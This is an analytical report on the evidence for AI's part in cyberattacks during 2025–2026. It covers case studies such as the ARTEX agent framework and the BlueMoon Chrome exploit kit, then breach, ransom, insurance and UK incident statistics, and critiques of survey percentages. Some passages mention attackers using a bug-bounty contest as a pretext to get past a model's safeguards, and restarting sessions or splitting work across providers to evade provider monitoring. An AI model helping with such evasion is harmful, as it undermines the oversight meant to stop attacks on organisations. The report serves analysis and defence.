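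The case is good evidence that such an attack can disrupt a large institution, but weaker evidence about AI's contribution, because the Commission has not published which steps the agents took, who the attackers were or what they wanted. According to ThreatRoundup, people still chose the targets and supervised the agents in the wider wave of attacks, although the term "AI-generated" suggests that nobody was in charge.

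### How large was the rise?

Neither the NCSC nor the FBI has published a count of incidents. Part of the rise may come from investigators recognising more of these attacks, since a widely used framework leaves similar traces at every victim. Some attackers left the word "artex" in the names their programs used to identify themselves to the systems they contacted. An investigator who would have recorded an ordinary intrusion in June could recognise the same activity as AI-assisted in October.

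Better recognition is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because AI-assisted intrusions probably did become more common. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Google's threat researchers also saw state and criminal groups increasingly adopt systems of several cooperating agents. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, responded to incidents at federal, state and local bodies.

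It is still unclear whether the total number of intrusions rose, because some ARTEX users may only have switched from other tools. The FBI describes newcomers with minimal expertise, who would add to the total, but it did not estimate how many there were.

### BlueMoon and the race against a patch

The groups that used BlueMoon were better resourced and chose their victims more carefully. BlueMoon is an exploit kit, a package of ready-made exploits. It attacks visitors to a web page through Google's Chrome browser and then takes control of their Windows computers. Proofpoint's *Once in a BlueMoon* identified four espionage groups using it from 28 August 2026. One was TA412, which the US government has tied to China's Ministry of State Security, and the paper linked or probably linked two others to China.

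TA412 attacked a small number of American non-profit groups, mining companies and commodity traders. Its members posed as students seeking internships, and sometimes exchanged several friendly emails with a target before sending the link. Another group approached US aerospace companies with fake business enquiries. *Mind the (Patch) Gap, Part 2* (Faris, 2026) describes a group that used several fake websites on 3 and 4 September. Volexity, the security company that published that account, uses its own names for the attackers, so its groups may overlap with Proofpoint's. No count of successful infections is public.

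The browser part of BlueMoon depended on a delay in Google's release process. Chrome is built on Chromium, whose source code is public. Chromium's developers added a fix for one of the flaws to that code on 7 August, but Chrome users did not receive it until 3 September. In the meantime, an attacker who studied the change could identify the flaw and attack Chrome users who did not yet have the fix. TA412's first known use of the flaw was 21 days after the fix became public and six days before the release.

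Proofpoint calls the two browser flaws "patch-gap" zero-days because the fix was public but no update had reached users. In *Multiple Chinese hacking groups seen using identical Chrome zero-day exploit*, Martin (2026) quotes Proofpoint researcher Mark Kelly as saying that turning a fix into a working exploit within four weeks used to be rare. Martin also reports that Google has begun moving Chrome to a two-week release cycle.

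The third flaw, in Windows, had no such public fix to work from. The code that exploited it was apparently compiled in 2025 and worked only on older versions of Windows. Proofpoint infers that the kit's author reused an existing exploit. This was the most traditional zero-day in the chain, and there is less reason to credit AI with the recent speed here than in any other part.

### Did AI write BlueMoon?

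Proofpoint found several signs of AI in the kit, though it considered none conclusive on its own. Long comments explained earlier failures and their fixes, and one referred to a handover document of the kind developers use to carry information from one AI session to the next. The code also mentioned a Google contest that rewards people for breaking Chrome's JavaScript engine. Whoever wrote the code may have entered the contest or used it as a pretext to get past a model's safeguards.

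Proofpoint's Selena Larson was more definite in her November talk. Coker reports that she said the attackers had used language models to write exploits from patch information, and that the exploits were highly flawed. They often malfunctioned and were conspicuous enough for defenders to identify easily.

The groups' versions differed in packaging, and some had the comments removed, but they shared the same exploit code. "There's no way that this is parallel development," Kelly said. The flaws Larson described were therefore in the kit that all the groups used, and neither account describes a well-made original that other attackers copied badly with AI. How the groups obtained the kit is unknown. A contractor may have sold it to several customers, or a government body may have distributed it.

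The kit's crudeness can be explained without AI. After a successful attack, the default version downloaded an ordinary program to the victim's disk and ran it, which gave security software several chances to detect it. Kelly attributed this to the rush to use the exploit before Chrome's update arrived. With only days left, an attacker gains more by using a working exploit immediately than by spending another month making it harder to detect.

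If AI did help, it let the groups do a difficult task faster in exchange for lower quality. That is still a gain in ability, because a well-made exploit that arrives after the update is of little use against people who install updates promptly. Current models could plausibly do this, since an open model has done the same with Firefox's fixes.

### Zero-days made with AI

The strongest evidence that AI makes attacks more sophisticated would be a zero-day that someone developed with AI and then used on victims. No public case clearly meets every part of that description.

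| Exploit | Was an update available? | Did AI help to develop it? | Did attackers use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login bypass that Google found in May 2026 | No | Google was confident that it did | Google may have stopped them first |
| BlueMoon's browser exploits | No, but the fix was public | Several signs, no proof | Yes |
| BlueMoon's Windows exploit | No | No clear evidence, and it probably dates from 2025 | Yes |
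| Exploits written by exploit_agent | Yes | Yes | Yes, with an unknown number of successes |

The login bypass is the closest to a proven case. It shows what a criminal group was ready to do, but it has no known victims.

This gap in the record is weak evidence that such attacks have not happened. OpenAI's models have found zero-days in tests, so the ability exists. Investigators linked the login bypass and BlueMoon to AI largely because of comments left in the code. If a careful group removed the comments, the exploit would look like any other zero-day, and nobody would have a reason to add it to the table.

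### Reach, novelty and skill

The five cases differ most in how many targets the attackers tried to reach and how much they already knew.

| Case | Known reach | What was new | Operators' own skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data extortion, 2025 | At least 17 organisations | Threats tailored to each victim's files | Disputed |
| GTG-1002, 2025 | About 30 targets and a handful of break-ins | An agent did most of the hands-on work | Probably high, with state backing |
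| FortiGate, 2026 | More than 600 devices | Little | Low |
| Attack frameworks, autumn 2026 | Unknown, but in many sectors and countries | Anyone could download the agent | From minimal to state-backed |
| BlueMoon, 2026 | A few chosen targets per group, victims unknown | Exploits ready before the update | High in choosing and deceiving targets |

The least skilled attackers reached the most targets, while the most advanced exploits went to attackers pursuing a few particular victims. AI did not create this pattern, which Herley predicted on economic grounds in 2010. Comparing attackers of the same kind before and after AI is more informative, and the cases suggest that AI affected each kind differently. An unskilled attacker got further into networks than they probably could have without AI, a lone extortionist handled a team's workload, and BlueMoon's author worked unusually fast.

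The cases fit better with AI raising weak attackers towards an average level than with AI enabling the strongest attackers to do unprecedented things. BlueMoon might be an exception, but GTG-1002 is not, because a state-backed group could have assigned people to the same work, and most of its attacks failed.

### The attacks nobody noticed

Each of these campaigns became public because of a mistake. The extortionist and GTG-1002 used a closed model whose provider monitored its use. The FortiGate attacker and the operator of exploit_agent each left a server open. ARTEX users generated a lot of conspicuous activity, and BlueMoon's author left comments in the code. An attacker who ran an open model privately, worked slowly and cleaned up afterwards would have avoided all of these mistakes.

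Attackers who use closed models may not be discovered either. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* points out that a state-backed group can restart sessions that look suspicious and split its work between providers.

If investigators recognise AI's role more often in noisy intrusions than in quiet ones, the known cases can greatly overstate the share that are noisy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI helps with 500 noisy intrusions and 500 quiet ones, and that investigators recognise its role in 20% of the noisy ones and 1% of the quiet ones. They would know of 100 noisy cases and five quiet ones. Noisy intrusions would make up about 95% of the known cases, but only half of all AI-assisted intrusions.

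This bias affects claims about what is typical more than claims about what is possible. One documented case is enough to establish that a low-skilled attacker with AI can break into hundreds of devices. The NCSC's description of the activity as noisy is reliable for the incidents it investigated, but it may not hold for AI-assisted intrusions in general. The low novelty of most known cases may not be typical either, since a group with an unusual method has the most reason to keep it hidden.

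## Incident, loss and exploitation statistics

Case reports show what AI did for particular attackers, but finding out whether attacks in general now succeed more often or do more damage requires records of outcomes, such as breaches, ransom payments, insurance claims and serious incidents. The trends in these records are mixed. Break-ins through software flaws have become more common in one large collection of breaches, while ransomware victims have become less likely to pay. Most of the records also end before the summer of 2026, when attackers could first download a hacking agent like ARTEX for free.

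### How intruders get in

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 breaches between November 2024 and October 2025. It counts an incident as a breach only if someone has confirmed that data reached an unauthorised party. Among breaches not caused by employees' errors or misuse, 31% began with an attacker exploiting a software flaw, up from 20% a year earlier. The share that began with stolen passwords, previously the most common way in, fell from 22% to 13%.

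Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) attributes the rise to slow patching rather than AI, and notes that the data predate the surge in AI-assisted vulnerability research. AI can help attackers find flaws and write exploits, but Verizon did not measure the share of breaches that involved AI. The headline of ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026) wrongly presents the 31% as that share.

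Verizon's figures support that explanation. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list of known exploited flaws, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time to a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43. If attackers start exploiting a flaw ten days after an organisation detects it, the organisation is exposed for 22 days when the fix takes 32 days and for 33 when it takes 43. If AI then cut the attackers' ten days to one, the exposure would grow from 33 days to 42. In this example, slower patching adds slightly more exposure (11 days) than a tenfold increase in the attackers' speed (9 days).

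Changes in data collection may also have raised the 31%. Verizon added contributors that year and gathered more data in bulk from large, publicly known extortion campaigns. If 200 of 1,000 breaches began with an exploit, adding 160 victims of a single campaign, all attacked through the same flaw, would raise the share from 20% to 31%. The share of breaches that began with stolen passwords fell partly because Verizon started listing pretexting, in which the attacker deceives someone with an invented story, often by phone, as a separate way in. Without that change, the share would have been 16%.

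Mandiant's records cover only the intrusions its own staff investigate. Exploits began 32% of them in 2025 and were the most common entry method for the sixth year running, so they took the lead well before ChatGPT's release. Email phishing made up 22% of Mandiant's cases in 2022, according to a summary on the news site Briefly. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives figures of 14% for 2024 and 6% for 2025.

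Criminals began using AI to write emails early on, but email phishing's share of these intrusions fell by almost three quarters. Kutscher attributes the drop to better automatic defences. In Verizon's larger dataset, phishing stayed at 16% of breaches, so the drop may be limited to Mandiant's clients. The number of successful phishing attacks could also have grown while their share fell, if other kinds of attack grew faster.

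Voice phishing, in which the attacker phones the victim, rose to 11% of Mandiant's cases. AI could have contributed, since Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes criminals advertising voice bots and customers praising how natural the bots sound. But Mandiant's percentages don't separate human callers from bots.

### Ransomware victims are paying less often

Ransomware appeared in 48% of the breaches in Verizon's latest data, up from 44%. The share of victims who refused to pay rose from 65% to 69%, according to SOCRadar (2026), and the median payment fell from $150,000 to $139,875.

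Multiplying the share of victims who pay by the median payment gives a rough estimate of a ransomware gang's income per victim. This estimate fell 17%, from $52,500 to about $43,400. The true average depends on the mean payment, which a few huge ransoms can pull far above the median. At these rates, a gang needs about 21% more victims to earn what it used to, so a rise in ransomware attacks could be a response to falling income, with or without AI.

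The decline is also evidence about the quality of attacks. Mandiant reports that ransomware gangs now target backups and the systems that control user accounts, so that victims can't recover without paying. In a case Sophos investigated, an attacker using the DragonForce ransomware sent the victim a probably AI-written analysis of the stolen data and the legal risks it created. If such methods had made extortion much more effective overall, more victims should have paid. However, Verizon's data end in October 2025, so they would not show a later effect.

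Many counts of ransomware victims rely on the names that gangs publish on their own websites. When Verizon compared these lists with confirmed cryptocurrency payments, only about 9% of each group's named victims had paid. SOCRadar takes this as a sign that gangs exaggerate their lists. The figure could also be low because victims who pay quickly may never appear on a list, and because investigators don't know every wallet that a gang uses. Either way, a longer list is weak evidence of more successful attacks.

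### Average losses and insurance claims

The average cost of a data breach reached a record $4.99 million in IBM's 2026 study, up 12% from the year before, according to Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). The law firm attributes the record partly to a steep rise in AI-based attacks. The average can't confirm that, because it can rise even when total losses fall. Suppose nine breaches cost $1 million each and a tenth costs $40 million, for an average of $4.9 million. If better defences prevent two of the $1 million breaches, the total falls from $49 million to $47 million, but the average rises to $5.9 million.

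A few very large losses can also dominate a year's total, so whether one such attack happens in December or January can decide whether a year looks bad. The carmaker Jaguar Land Rover reported about £196 million in direct costs from an attack in 2025, according to Constantin's *NCSC annual review* (2026). That is more than the total of 1,000 losses of £150,000 each. The retailer Marks and Spencer expected to lose over £300 million from a ransomware attack, according to Slaughter and May's *Same warnings, same threats, bigger consequences* (2025).

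Insurance claims have an advantage over most other loss data because insurers know how many organisations they cover. They can separate claim frequency (the share of policyholders who claim in a year) from severity (the average cost of a claim). Multiplying the two gives the cost per policy:

cost per policy = claim frequency × average claim

If AI mainly made attacks on small targets profitable, claim frequency should rise and the average claim should shrink. For example, if frequency rose from 2% to 3% of policies and the average claim fell from $100,000 to $60,000, claims would be 50% more common, but the cost per policy would drop from $2,000 to $1,800. If AI instead helped attackers break into richer organisations, the average claim should grow.

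The number and size of insurance claims can change even when attackers' behaviour does not. An insurer that starts selling to small firms will receive smaller claims on average, and one that requires customers to protect their logins with one-time codes will receive fewer. Fraud losses reported to the FBI are even harder to interpret, because the total depends on both how many victims there are and how many come forward.

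### Serious incidents in the UK

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) counts the incidents that need its help and rates how serious they are. It calls an incident nationally significant if it causes sustained disruption to essential services or affects national security. The agency's reporting year runs from September to August.

| | Year to August 2025 | Year to August 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
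| Reports received | 1,727 | 1,831 | +6% |
| Incidents that needed the NCSC's support | 429 | 337 | −21% |
| Nationally significant incidents | 204 | 80 | −61% |

The first year's figures come from Infosecurity Magazine's *UK* (2025) and the second year's from Constantin. *UK* also reports 89 nationally significant incidents for the year to August 2024. The number of serious incidents therefore more than doubled and then fell below its initial level. NCSC (2024) had already stated in its review that criminals were using AI to increase the volume and impact of attacks. The 2025 rise would have seemed to confirm this and the 2026 fall to refute it, although AI kept improving throughout.

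The reason for the fall is unclear. It is too large to be ordinary chance if incidents happen independently, but they often don't, because a single flaw in popular software can cause dozens at once. The reporting year ended on 31 August, just before the NCSC saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, so that rise will appear only in the next annual figures.

Counts of the gravest attacks are too small for a single year's change to mean much. "Highly significant" incidents went from 1 to 4 to 12 to 18 over the four years to August 2025, according to Advania's *NCSC annual review 2025* (2025). For independent events, the margin of error for the difference between two counts is roughly twice the square root of their sum. That is about 11 for 12 and 18, so the latest increase of 6 could easily be chance. The rise from 1 to 18 is too large to be chance. *Quarter One sees significant cyber incidents*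 (2026), from New Zealand's NCSC, reports three highly significant incidents in the first quarter of 2026, the country's first since the 2021/22 financial year. Three incidents are too few to establish a trend.

RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* (2026) covers a lecture in which the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that the agency had managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026. The agency believed that about 75% of them were linked to states. Unlike criminals looking for money, states may decide how many such attacks to order based more on politics than on cost, so a change in the number of state-linked incidents is poor evidence about the economics of AI.

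### What speed can reveal

Attackers have become faster by several measures, but automation alone could produce some of these gains. CrowdStrike reports an average of 29 minutes from break-in to lateral movement. An intruder with a stolen administrator password can spread immediately by using a simple script to try it on every computer in the network, so moving quickly doesn't require much skill.

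SecurityWeek reports that the hand-off time between gangs has fallen steadily since 2023. This time is an even weaker measure of skill because the hand-off is often automated.

The time attackers take to exploit a newly announced flaw is more informative, provided that nobody has published a working exploit. Sophos gives two examples from 2026. Attackers exploited a flaw in Ivanti Sentry, which controls phones' access to company systems, within 24 hours of someone publishing demonstration code, so they may only have had to adapt that code. Another group took 36 hours to exploit a flaw in LiteLLM, which connects software to AI models. In June CISA gave US federal agencies three days to fix the highest-risk flaws, and cited AI as one reason defenders have less time.

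Exploitation before a fix exists is the best sign of skill among these measures, because someone has to discover the flaw. Kutscher reports that the use of zero-days grew in 2025, and that the average time to exploit a flaw fell to an estimated −7 days, meaning seven days before the fix. Kutscher concludes that attackers now routinely strike before a fix is available, but the average alone doesn't show this. If attackers exploited nine flaws five days after the fix and a tenth 115 days before it, the average would also be −7 days. The median, or the share of flaws exploited before a fix, would show whether such attacks are routine.

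Even a real increase in zero-days can overstate how many attackers have become more skilled. One capable developer can supply several groups, as apparently happened with BlueMoon, and groups like Medusa get their early exploits from others.

Dwell time, the time that intruders go unnoticed, could measure stealth. Kutscher thinks its rise in Mandiant's records probably reflects growing sophistication, but Mandiant's fuller report explains it more simply by the kinds of cases the company handled. Many involved espionage or North Koreans who had taken remote IT jobs under false identities, and both kinds had a median dwell time of 122 days. Espionage groups made up 16% of the groups Mandiant observed, up from 8%. The overall median could therefore have risen without any single group becoming stealthier.

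| Measure | Latest figure | Could automation alone explain an improvement? | Could it show greater skill? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in to lateral movement | 29 minutes on average | Yes | Only weakly |
| Hand-off between gangs | 22 seconds (median) | Yes | No |
| Announcement of a flaw to first attack | 24 to 36 hours in two cases | Yes, if exploit code is public | Yes, if attackers had to write the exploit |
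| Fix to first attack | −7 days on average | Not easily | Yes, for whoever found the flaw |
| Time unnoticed in the network | 14 days (median) | No | Yes, if the mix of cases stays the same |

Faster exploitation also matters less than these figures suggest, because attackers make heavy use of old flaws. An AI model that writes an exploit in an hour adds little when a working one has been available for years. Verizon examined 991 flaws from CISA's list that showed some sign of attack over 12 months. Attackers exploited nearly half of them on an average of 96% of days, and 80% of that group dated from before 2024.

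The number of newly discovered flaws has grown sharply, but exploitation may not have kept pace. Horne said in November that the Linux kernel project alone had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a single month. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC described a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. The two statements are compatible because those attacks used familiar weaknesses rather than the newly discovered flaws.

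### Few new kinds of attack

Sophos draws on investigations and telemetry from more than 625,000 customers. It concludes that AI is making familiar attacks faster, and that evidence of entirely new types of attack is "limited rather than absent".

Its main example is an attacker it calls STAC6994. In May 2026 Sophos found the attacker's development environment running on a rogue device inside a customer's network. About a dozen AI agents wrote malware and tested it on virtual machines running security products from Sophos and a competitor. Some agents looked for published hacking techniques to reproduce, while others ran the tests and recorded the results. The agents built nearly 80 modules that tried more than 70 ways of avoiding detection, and did in days what would have taken a human developer weeks. A person still reviewed the work. The agents reported almost complete success against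 the security products, but Sophos found the evidence did not fully support this. The attacker later used the output to steal data and deploy ransomware.

This attacker used no new type of attack but may still have become more sophisticated, because testing malware against security products until it gets through is a way to make it harder to detect. The absence of new attack types is therefore weaker evidence than it seems against the view that AI improves the quality of attacks. A more useful measure would be how often malware developed this way escapes detection, compared with the same attacker's earlier malware.

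Other casework is mostly consistent with Sophos's findings. Constantin reports that in 88% of incidents at large UK organisations, attackers got in by familiar methods, namely phishing, misusing valid accounts, or exploiting public-facing applications or remote services. Sophos reports that the security company GuidePoint considers fears of fully autonomous ransomware overstated, and that the IT company ConnectWise found AI had made established tactics faster and more convincing without creating new categories.

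Verizon tried to measure novelty by counting the known malware programs that already used each technique attackers had developed with AI's help. The median was 55 programs, and fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique found in at most one known program. This is good evidence that attackers mostly ask AI for familiar functions, but the measure can't detect a better way of performing a familiar function. For example, VoidLink's made-to-order rootkits would count as an ordinary technique because malware authors have been writing rootkits for decades.

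Google's reports of an AI-written zero-day and of exploit_agent are the main evidence that AI makes attacks more sophisticated. Google-owned Mandiant also writes that AI adds "a new layer of sophistication" to attacks, but says these attacks still depend on basic security gaps. Sophos itself warns that AI's role is invisible in many incidents. It could study STAC6994's methods only because the attacker had left their development environment on a device that Sophos could examine.

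### Why a rising total does not point to AI

Several other things changed over the same years, and each could produce more breaches or faster ones.

Organisations depend on more outside software and services, and the share of breaches that involved a third party rose from 30% to 48% in Verizon's data. Verizon counts a flaw in software that the victim bought as third-party involvement, so part of this rise overlaps with the growth in exploitation. But one break-in at a supplier can expose hundreds of its customers, which raises the number of victims without extra work for the attacker.

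The trade in stolen access has also grown more efficient. Of the ransomware victims whose passwords had leaked before the attack, half had suffered the leak within the previous 95 days, according to Help Net Security. The share of Mandiant's ransomware cases that began with an earlier intrusion, often by another group, rose from 15% to 30% in a year. A gang that buys access can spend its time on more victims, much as it could if AI carried out the intrusions.

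Defenders also have far more to fix. Verizon analysed scans of company systems and found 527 million instances of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited in 2025, compared with 69 million in 2022, across a roughly constant number of organisations. Four weeks after detection, 184 million were still unfixed, about six times as many as in 2022. AI may contribute to this backlog. If researchers use it to find more flaws, organisations have more updates to install and fall further behind, so breaches could increase even if no attacker used AI.

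Better detection can make attacks look more common than before. In 2025 Mandiant's clients discovered 52% of intrusions themselves, up from 43% a year earlier.

Police action reduces attacks and could hide an effect of AI. If AI raised the number of attacks by 30% and arrests and server seizures then cut the resulting number by 25%, the total would fall by 2.5%. Someone who looked only at the total would conclude that AI had made no difference. Neither a flat total nor a rising one is therefore enough to show whether AI had an effect.

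Finally, the set of companies that collect the data changes. Some of Verizon's contributors leave and others join, and the share of financially motivated groups in Mandiant's data fell from 55% to 41% in a single year. Following a fixed set of organisations would remove this problem but not the others.

### A study that could isolate AI's effect

To separate AI's effect on fraud from the effects of other changes, researchers need to compare two groups of potential victims that AI affected differently but that were otherwise alike. Japan and the UK are one such pair, because language models helped foreign fraudsters more with Japanese than with English, which many of them could already write. If AI increased fraud, fraud should have grown faster in Japan than in the UK after late 2022.

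Economists call this method difference-in-differences. In its simplest form,

effect of AI = change in fraud where language help mattered most − change where it mattered least

Anything that raised fraud equally in both countries, such as new payment apps or a larger supply of stolen passwords, cancels out.

Comparing absolute increases can give the opposite result from comparing relative ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that successful business email compromise rose from 10 to 25 cases per 100,000 firms in Japan and from 100 to 130 in the UK. Subtracting the UK increase from the Japanese one gives 15 − 30 = −15, which suggests that AI protected Japanese firms. But the rate grew by a factor of 2.5 in Japan and 1.3 in the UK, and the ratio of those factors, about 1.9, suggests the opposite. When starting levels are this far apart, the relative comparison usually makes more sense, and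 researchers should commit to it before they see the data.

The study should count completed frauds, since message counts depend on filters and on who reports the messages. An insurer with customers in many countries would be a good source if it used the same definition of a claim everywhere and followed the same customers from about 2019. The data must include the years before ChatGPT because, if fraud in Japan was already growing faster than in the UK, researchers without those years would mistake an old trend for an effect of AI.

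Including more countries would strengthen the comparison. If AI translation contributed to the rise in fraud, fraud should have grown most where outsiders had found the language hardest. Researchers could also check an outcome that AI translation should not affect, such as break-ins through unpatched firewalls. If those break-ins also rose faster in Japan, something other than language must have changed there.

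The study would still measure only what language models added to translation software, which fraudsters had before 2022. If criminals moved from British to Japanese victims, fraud would fall in one country and rise in the other, and the difference would exaggerate the worldwide increase. Causes other than better translation could also affect the results, since Proofpoint's recent phishing figures rose most in the UK, where better translation is an unlikely cause.

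The language comparison also can't measure AI's effect on hacking. To measure that, researchers could compare flaws in open-source software with flaws in closed software. Anyone can read a fix to open-source software, as with the Chromium change behind BlueMoon, but with closed software an attacker first has to reverse-engineer the update. If AI speeds up exploit writing, the time from fix to first attack should have shortened sooner and further for open-source software, at least until models became good at reverse engineering. The same network of sensors would have to record the attacks throughout, and the researchers would have to exclude flaws with published exploit code.

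## Surveys, forecasts and disputed percentages

Records of breaches, ransoms and insurance claims rarely show whether the attacker used AI, so researchers have labelled certain gangs as AI users, survey companies have questioned victims, and officials have made forecasts. Two of the resulting claims made headlines, one that AI was behind 80% of ransomware attacks and the other that it was linked to 84%. The two percentages measure different things, so they do not confirm each other, and neither is a count of attacks in which investigators found AI.

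### Eight gangs out of ten

In April 2025, two researchers at the business school MIT Sloan and two employees of the cybersecurity company Safe Security published a working paper, *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025). The paper attributed 2,272 of 2,811 ransomware incidents, or 80.83%, to "AI-enabled Threat Actors".

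The researchers listed gangs that they believed used AI, then counted every attack by those gangs as AI-driven, including 815 by LockBit alone. If a gang had used a chatbot just once, to translate a ransom note, all of its attacks would have counted.

The figure of 2,811, presented as the total of all recorded attacks, appears to cover only ten gangs. Another table in the paper lists the ten "AI-associated" gangs with the most incidents, and their figures for 2024 add up to exactly 2,811. Leaving out two of them, Play and Medusa, gives 2,272. So 80.83% is the other eight gangs' share of the attacks by all ten. Because the paper calls all ten AI-associated, the same data could equally have given 100%.

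The paper's evidence about individual gangs is thin. For LockBit and several others, the paper cites general overviews from CISA. For Akira, it cites a web page warning that the gang was "poised" to start AI-driven attacks in 2025, which isn't evidence that the gang used AI in 2024. FunkSec, the listed gang with the strongest evidence of AI use, accounted for only 74 of the 2,811 incidents (2.6%).

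Siegel and colleagues also cited WannaCry and NotPetya, two self-spreading programs from 2017, as examples of AI-powered attacks. They wrote that AI-powered ransomware can turn off antivirus software and delete backups, although ordinary ransomware had done both for years.

Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who monitors many ransomware gangs, called the paper "absolutely ridiculous". According to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*, he said the paper claimed, falsely and without evidence, that almost every major ransomware group uses AI, and even treated the long-defunct Emotet malware as AI-driven. Marcus Hutchins, another security expert, said he laughed at the title and laughed harder at the methodology.

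MIT Sloan then took the paper down, with a note that it was being updated after "some recent reviews". Siegel promised a new version and said the main points were that AI use in ransomware was increasing, that someone should find a way to measure it, and that companies could prepare. Those points are reasonable but much weaker than the original summary, which stated as a finding that AI "drives 80% of the ransomware attacks".

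MIT Sloan also gave its blog post about the paper a more neutral title. Techzine reported that Safe Security funded the collaboration and that two MIT professors sat on the company's board. Regardless of this conflict of interest, the arithmetic does not support the percentage.

### What "linked" means

On 14 October 2026 CBS News published *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*, an article based on Semperis' *Ransomware Risk Report*. Semperis sells tools for protecting and restoring identity systems, which control who can log in to a network. It surveyed 1,200 IT and security professionals, all at organisations that had suffered at least one successful ransomware attack, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Ransomware pressure now reaches employees’ homes and families*.

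Semperis reports that 84% of attacks "weaponized AI in some way". It also reports that 40% of respondents were victims of an "AI-based" attack and that 44% said the attackers had exploited the organisation's own AI agents or systems. These two figures add up to 84%, so the headline figure may be their sum. If so, more than half of the cases concern AI that belonged to the victim. An attacker who tricks a company's assistant into revealing files is exploiting a real weakness, but doesn't need any AI to do it.

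The headline also presented a share of victims as a share of attacks, although the article's first sentence correctly refers to 84% of surveyed victims. The two shares can differ because 69% of the organisations had been successfully attacked more than once within a year. If 100 organisations each suffered four attacks, and 84 of them noticed AI in one of the four, AI would have affected 84% of the victims but only 21% of the attacks.

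Other answers raise doubts about how well the sample represents ransomware victims in general. In this survey, 59% said their organisation had paid a ransom, compared with 31% in Verizon's data. Physical intrusion by the attackers was reported by 19%, which is surprisingly high for a crime usually committed remotely. Either Semperis surveyed unusually hard-hit organisations or some respondents answered inaccurately.

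Victims also have few ways of knowing what tools an attacker used. Three weeks after the headline, the security company Bitdefender published an investigation of a ransomware attack on European schools in which a person and an AI agent shared the work. Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* called it the first such case the team had investigated. If 40% of ransomware attacks were AI-based in that sense, professional investigators should have seen many. The respondents probably had smaller uses in mind, such as emails that seemed to be written by a chatbot.

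### Asking victims about uplift

Proofpoint's *65% of Organisations Affected by Ransomware Say AI Made Attacks More Effective* (2026) describes the company's survey of 953 security professionals in 12 countries in March and April 2026. Proofpoint wrote in its *2026 AI-Era Ransomware Report* (2026) that 65% of ransomware victims "confirmed" that AI had made the attack more effective.

Victims cannot confirm that AI made an attack more effective, because they would need to know how the same attack would have gone without it. The headline of Palmer (2026), *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness*, is more accurate because it attributes the claim to victims. Another finding, that 40% of attacks looked legitimate enough for employees not to suspect them, is closer to something respondents could observe. But people also fell for convincing emails before chatbots, so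 without a comparable figure from 2021, the 40% is weak evidence of AI's effect.

Proofpoint sells email protection, and the survey found that 47% of incidents began with a malicious link. Proofpoint's strategy chief, Ryan Kalember, made a more restrained claim than the one in the headline. Greenberg quotes him as saying that AI "hasn't fundamentally changed ransomware" but has improved the attacks that lead to it.

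Securin, another security company, also concluded that AI was lowering the barriers to ransomware and increasing its scale without fully automating it, according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *Ransomware Report Finds AI Accelerating, Not Replacing Human-Led Attacks*. Securin based this on thousands of confirmed victims of 117 gangs, though a list of victims doesn't show how the gangs worked.

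General opinion surveys are weaker evidence still. In Halcyon's *The Ransomware Gap in the AI Era* (2026), 78% of 100 senior security executives said that AI helps attackers and 6% said that it helps defenders. With only 100 respondents, the margin of error on the 78% is about 8 points. The executives' confidence also didn't match their experience, since 99% were confident that they could detect an attack but 49% had fallen victim to one. BetaNews' *Confidence in ransomware recovery is high but actual success rates remain low* covers a survey by the software company OpenText, in which 52% reported more phishing or ransomware "due to AI". Respondents may well have seen an increase, but they had to guess whether AI caused it.

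### A 56% surge and an 89% rise

IBM's annual study covers all kinds of breach, not just ransomware. According to IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* (2026), more than one in four of 602 organisations breached between March 2025 and February 2026 reported AI-generated attacks. In the UK, the figure was 22%. IBM also announced that AI-driven attacks had "surged 56%" worldwide.

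If the 56% refers to the same measure, the share of organisations reporting such attacks rose from about 16% to about 25%. This does not mean that the number of attacks grew by 56%. The nine-point rise is probably too large to be chance, because the margin of error for the difference between two surveys of 600 organisations each would be about 4.5 points. But the organisations surveyed change from year to year, and respondents who have heard another year of news about AI may be quicker to blame it.

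The types of attack suggest that victims report the AI they can recognise. Deepfake impersonation, which uses a fake voice or video of a real person, made up 45% of the AI-enabled attacks and phishing only 17%. Yet AI wrote about half of the spam that Barracuda caught in April 2025. A victim who discovers a video call was fake knows AI was involved, but a well-written email looks the same whoever wrote it. IBM's figure could therefore be too low for phishing and about right for deepfakes.

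Palmer (2026), in *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike*, reports CrowdStrike's figure that AI-enabled attacks rose 89% in a year. This growth rate doesn't show what share of attacks used AI. If the total number of attacks stayed the same, the share could have risen from 1% to 1.9% or from 40% to 76%. The count would also grow if CrowdStrike's analysts got better at recognising AI, or if they learned that a busy group had started using it and counted all of that group's attacks.

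The table compares these figures with two from the email evidence.

| Source | What counts as AI involvement | Share of what | Figure | What the company sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siegel and colleagues | The gang is on a list of AI users | Attacks by ten gangs | 80.83% | Security products (Safe Security, the co-author) |
| Semperis, broad | AI "in some way", apparently including the victim's own | Surveyed ransomware victims | 84% | Identity protection and recovery |
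| Semperis, narrow | The attack was "AI-based" | Surveyed ransomware victims | 40% | The same |
| Proofpoint | The victim thinks AI made the attack more effective | Surveyed ransomware victims | 65% | Email protection |
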